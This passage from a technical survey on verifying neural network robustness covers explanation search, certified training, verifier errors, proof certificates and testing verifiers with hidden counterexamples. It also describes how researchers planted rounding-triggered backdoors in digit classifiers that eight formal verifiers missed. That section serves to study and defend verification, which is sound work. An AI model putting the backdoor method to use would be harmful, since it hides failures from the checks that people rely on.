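|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

On three of the four networks, FAME gave smaller explanations in less time. It can do this because it frees features in a different order. On the fourth, the fully connected traffic-sign network, its explanations were 6% larger, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. For that network, the paper lists an average of 243 fixed features after one round and 333 after all rounds. Further rounds can only reduce the number of fixed features, so the two averages may not cover the same images.

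FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its bounds. To estimate how many features it fixes unnecessarily, FAME attacks each feature that is still fixed. If an attack finds a counterexample when that feature varies along with those already free, the feature has to stay fixed. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, the attacks found no counterexample for an average of 220 features, so these might have been unnecessary. VeriX+ then spent about 130 seconds per image on them and removed none. Most of these features may be necessary, or Marabou may have run out of time on them.

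FAME and FaVeX, which lets undecided features vary, both rely on attacks late in the search, when the region is large and the bounds are loose.

### Training a network for its verifier

Users who can retrain the network can also use certified training, which includes a verifier's bound in the training loss so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. In the table from Salman and colleagues, the network trained on bounds was almost as easy to verify with greedy bounds as with the mixed-integer verifier.

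*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* explains how current methods do this. They run an attack on each training image and also compute an interval bound on the margin, then train the network to raise a weighted average of the two:

(1 - α) · margin at the attacked input + α · interval lower bound.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives training on the interval bound alone. Intervals give the loosest bounds but work better in training than tighter relaxations, partly because interval bounds change more smoothly with the weights.

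The method in this 2026 paper adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same shape. The new network, the student, also learns to reproduce the values the teacher computes just before its last layer. Certification used branch and bound on both networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Network | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
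| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

The last column covers only the first 500 test images, so it can exceed the accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 teachers, even a complete verifier can prove robustness for almost no images within the time limit, so choosing one over an incomplete verifier would hardly help. For the students, the proven accuracy is close to the accuracy under attack. But their ordinary accuracy is lower than the teachers', by 7 percentage points at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and 23 at the larger one.

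Using a teacher brought modest gains over the same training without one. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, average certified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, warn that differences of this size can be due to chance. They trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, but the share of images that α,β-CROWN certified at a radius of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was up to 11.8 points.

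These networks had ordinary training, though, and certified training seems to give more consistent results. The two CIFAR-10 averages above, each based on six training runs, have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.25 points. The warning is therefore most relevant to searches on networks with ordinary training, where retraining with another seed could change the certified region more than switching to a better verifier.

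### Choosing a method and combining them

The choice depends mainly on what the user needs to show and whether the network was trained for certification.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Any safe region is enough, or only the order of the radii matters | Incomplete bounds |
| The network is so large that a complete verifier usually times out | Incomplete bounds with an attack |
| The network had certified training | Incomplete bounds, then a complete verifier for the few undecided regions |
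| The network is small and had ordinary training | Complete verifier |
| The user must show that a box is maximal or that a feature has to stay fixed | An attack, then a complete verifier where the attack fails |

Tools often combine the methods. Complete verifiers usually run an attack and compute fast bounds before they branch. A search can also improve the slopes by gradient ascent after computing the fast bounds and before branching.

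A failed attack can still help the search for a proof. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) alternates between looking for counterexamples and looking for a proof, and uses the lowest-margin input found so far to guide the proof search. Davis and colleagues explain that attacks in VERAPAK also reduce the number of verifier queries, because they identify unsafe regions before the verifier has to examine them.

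How many queries this order saves depends on the search. In the two-input example, the triangle relaxation and an attack narrow the robustness radius to between 1/3 and 1/2. Reaching a precision of 0.001 then takes eight queries to a complete verifier, instead of the ten needed when starting from the interval between 0 and 0.9. The two queries saved are probably among the easier ones. A search for a robust explanation can save far more queries, because each feature that the bounds free or an attack rules out may save a separate query.

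## When the verifier's answer is wrong

Every search described so far assumes that the verifier is sound. But the argument for soundness usually concerns a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network and the verifier both round their results.

### Where wrong answers come from

A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change a sum. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 - 2^53 in double precision. The result is 0 because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, but 2^53 - 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Precision can also change a sum, as with 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on different computers.

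Mixed-integer solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. The constraint a ≤ u·d should force a neuron's output a to 0 when d is 0. If the solver accepts d = 0.000001 as zero and u is a million, a can still reach 1. This loosens the problem and can produce a false counterexample. A solver that wrongly discards a branch can produce a false proof. Software bugs can cause either kind of wrong answer.

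### What an error does to a search

A false proof has the same effect on bisection as a timeout recorded as a proof. In the two-input example, if the verifier wrongly declares the ball of radius 0.525 safe but correctly refutes every larger ball, the search ends with a certified radius of 0.525, above the robustness radius of 0.5.

The refutations are consistent with the false proof, but a counterexample may contradict it. For example, a counterexample at (0.51, 0) would lie inside the ball that the verifier certified. A search can check every counterexample against its certified regions with very little computation. It can also run the network on points between a counterexample and the reference input, which may reveal a violation inside the certified ball.

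If the verifier wrongly certifies a box during a search for a robust explanation, the search frees a feature that has to stay fixed. Every later box also contains the missed violation, so a correct verifier refutes every later query. The search then fixes all the remaining features and returns an explanation that is both too large and wrong. To detect this, the search can reset the feature under test to its reference value in each counterexample and run the network again. If the resulting input still violates the property, the verifier had wrongly certified an earlier box that contains it.

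A false counterexample leaves the certified region safe but can make it smaller than necessary. Suppose MaRVeL has certified the box [-0.4, 0.4]² and the verifier returns (-0.5, 0) as a counterexample, though the real margin there is 1. MaRVeL then freezes the lower limit of x1 at -0.4. If the upper limit of x1 also stays at 0.4, the box's area can approach only 0.96 instead of 1.68.

### Replaying a counterexample

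Running the network once on (-0.5, 0) exposes this error. This check is less conclusive when the margin is close to zero. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the verification competition allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

In the two-input example, the ball of radius 0.49998 is safe, with a lowest margin of 0.00004. This margin occurs at (0.49998, 0), where class A scores 1 and class B scores 0.99996. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 would count this input as a counterexample, although another tool could correctly prove the ball safe.

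In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input and replayed each counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs trained networks.

| Input lies in the region | Recomputed output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Violates the property | Correct, and shows that any "proved" answer is wrong |
| Yes | Within 0.0001 of a violation | Full points, but no penalty for tools that answered "proved" |
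| Yes | Further from a violation | Incorrect |
| No | Any | Incorrect |

Replaying a counterexample shows whether the input violates the property in that program on that computer. The result may differ on another computer or in exact real arithmetic. A search should therefore replay counterexamples in the software and on the hardware that will run the network, and treat margins within rounding error as undecided.

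The effect of a margin error on the radius depends on how steeply the margin falls. In the example, an error of 0.0001 changes the radius by only 0.00005. If the margin were almost flat near the boundary, the same error could change the radius far more.

Across the 3,373 queries in the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These totals include missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many false proofs each tool gave. The organisers can also miss a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

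### Checking a proof

Running the network on a single input cannot confirm a proof, so the verifier has to supply a certificate, which a separate program called a proof checker examines. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate that contains a copy of the verifier's search tree and a list of multipliers for each leaf. The checker multiplies the leaf's linear constraints by these numbers and adds them together. If the resulting inequality is impossible, such as 1 ≤ 0.8, the leaf contains no counterexample.

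The earlier proof for the box with limit 0.4 has three leaves. A counterexample would need the two ReLU outputs to sum to at least 1.

| Leaf | What a counterexample must satisfy | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 non-negative | 1 ≤ 2·x1; x1 ≤ 0.4 | 1, 2 | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| x1 + x2 non-negative, x1 - x2 negative | 1 ≤ x1 + x2; x1 ≤ 0.4; x2 ≤ 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 ≤ 0.8 |
| x1 + x2 negative | 1 ≤ a; a ≤ 0.5·(x1 - x2) + 0.4; x1 ≤ 0.4; -x2 ≤ 0.4 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 ≤ 0.8 |

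In the last row, a is the second neuron's output under the triangle relaxation. The relaxation uses bounds on that neuron's input, so the checker has to confirm those bounds too.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as fractions, so the checker can use exact arithmetic. A solver error can cause a certificate to be rejected, but it can't make a false proof pass. The paper also proves that d + 1 constraints are enough for such a contradiction, where d is the number of variables. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) closes each leaf with either a checked certificate or a validated counterexample.

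The user still has to trust the checker, but it is much simpler than a verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct is usually intractable, so developers should prove the checker correct instead. Marabou can produce certificates and has a built-in checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network verification that has a formal proof of correctness. Davis and colleagues point out that such a checker validates one answer at a time, whereas their own proof about VERAPAK's splitting covers every run.

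Certificates don't yet cover all the methods that make verifiers fast. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) addresses verifiers that replace the network with a simpler one. In its approach, an existing proof-producing verifier proves that the simpler network has the property, and a new method proves that the result also holds for the original.

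Even a fully checked certificate usually applies to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Checking the certificate protects against bugs in the verifier and errors from solver tolerances, but not against rounding in the deployed network.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Developers can also test a verifier on regions they know to be unsafe. The verifier's initial attack must not find the counterexamples, because finding one would end the query before the proof stage. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes 26 small networks trained to contain 206 such counterexamples.

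They chose a random point near the edge of each region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere. They then ran stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and discarded every counterexample these attacks found.

The percentages in their results correspond to the following numbers of false proofs.

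| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Networks with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Networks with average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Networks with tanh activations, and vision transformers |
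| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou don't support vision transformers, so they did not face those queries.

An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of values with its average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used the library auto_LiRPA, which treated the distance between patches as equal to their width. When the two differed, the library computed invalid bounds without a warning. Because both verifiers shared this code, their agreement was not independent evidence that a region was safe. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

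Comparing different tools' answers had already failed to catch errors in the 2023 competition. Marabou reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou and colleagues included as many ordinary regions as unsafe ones so that developers could not guess the answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a version in which every region contains a counterexample. Any proof is therefore suspect, but a developer who knows this could avoid every penalty by never answering "proved" on this set.

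### Networks that change with the computer

Szász and colleagues asked whether verifiers that are sound for a network computed with real numbers are also sound for the deployed network. They added backdoors to a handwritten-digit classifier robustly trained with a radius of 0.1. Each backdoor depends on a detector neuron, which adds up constants and triggers wrong predictions if rounding changes the sum.

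The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then adds ω = 2^53 and subtracts it, which gives 512. If ω is added first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic in the original order finds no rounding error, so its bounds exclude 0.

They ran the networks in eight environments, one for each combination of library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 digits. The verifiers included MIPVerify, MN-BaB, DeepPoly and DeepZ, along with β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both part of α,β-CROWN.

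| Backdoor | Environments where it was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order1, which many orders trigger | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2, harder for interval bounds | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3, the detector with 512 ones | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Change of precision | Active at the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |

When a backdoor was active, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. A quick accuracy test in the same environment would reveal the drop, but a later change of environment could activate the backdoor again. In PyTorch on a GPU, for instance, the Order1 network failed on single images but worked normally on batches of ten.

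None of the eight environments triggered Order3, so it is debatable whether it shows a practical failure. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover every possible order, because it is very hard to list the orders a real system might use. The result on precision doesn't depend on this argument.

They prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if the deployment always adds in the same order and the verifier matches the deployment's order, precision and rounding. The guarantee doesn't cover other cases, and they offer no general remedy.

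### False certificates from a verified certifier

These backdoors require an attacker who chooses the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary networks. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance, here in the Euclidean norm. A certifier can therefore prove robustness within a radius ε by checking that

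margin at the reference input > L · ε.

L usually overestimates the change, so this slack might absorb the rounding errors. Murray tested an existing certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network.

In one search, Murray looked for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary where the certifier had certified one at a radius that included the other. He used an attack to cross the boundary, then bisected back towards the original image, and stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of three image classifiers. In single precision, the radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below any change of practical interest.

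A second search, among real test images at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for digits, found no false certificates for the ordinary networks. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. Near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the cancellation leaves large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search refuted 24 of these certificates. After similar changes to other networks, it refuted 204 certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a colour photograph classifier.

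### Subtracting the rounding error

Murray's correction requires a larger margin:

computed margin - L · ε - (rounding error at the reference input + largest rounding error in the ball) > 0.

Both error terms are necessary because L applies only to the real-number network. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two nearly identical inputs. The proof therefore goes from the computed margin at the reference input to the real margin there, then to the real margin at another input in the ball, and finally to the computed margin at that input.

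The method bounds the error layer by layer. It multiplies the error from the previous layer by the most the current layer can amplify it, then adds the new rounding error. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the computer to store. Running a double-precision copy of the network before deployment can tighten these bounds.

The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision.

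| Task | Real-number check | Corrected check | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate from both searches and took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input. In half precision (16 bits per number), it certified nothing. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

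A region search could use the same idea with a complete verifier. If rounding changes the margin by at most E anywhere in the region, proving that the margin in real arithmetic stays above E also proves the deployed network robust there. This matters more for exact searches than for Lipschitz certificates, because exact searches extend the region until almost no margin is left. In the two-input example, stopping at a radius of 0.499 leaves a margin of 0.002, which is thousands of times the rounding error of a single-precision addition near 1.

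### Counterexamples that people would accept

A counterexample can be valid on every computer and still not show that the network made a mistake. Suppose a handwritten 0 looks a little like a 6, and a small change to the image switches the network's prediction from 0 to 6. The network is not robust to that change, but a person might accept either label.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with α,β-CROWN. Instead of human judges, they used nine other digit classifiers and accepted a label if at least three chose it. For colour photographs, they required at least four of 13 classifiers. By this measure, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4%) had an acceptable label. The paper's headline rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs match only the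 first network and radius in each group.

They also checked the results for those two networks by hand. The counts imply that 79 of 695 digit counterexamples (11%) and 35 of 615 photograph counterexamples (6%) were acceptable, so the substitute judges missed many of the acceptable ones.

On all three digit networks, the share of acceptable counterexamples was lower at a radius of 0.05 than at 0.03. This may be because a larger share of the counterexamples at small radii comes from images that were already ambiguous.

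An acceptable counterexample unnecessarily limits the region in a region search. Afzal and colleagues therefore changed the property so that the network may predict any label that the other classifiers accept for the original image. On the digit network they checked by hand, the share of acceptable counterexamples fell to 3.2%, and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307.

The new query forbids only some of the outputs that the old one forbade, so a search can keep all its earlier proofs. It must recheck each earlier counterexample, because that counterexample's label may now be allowed.
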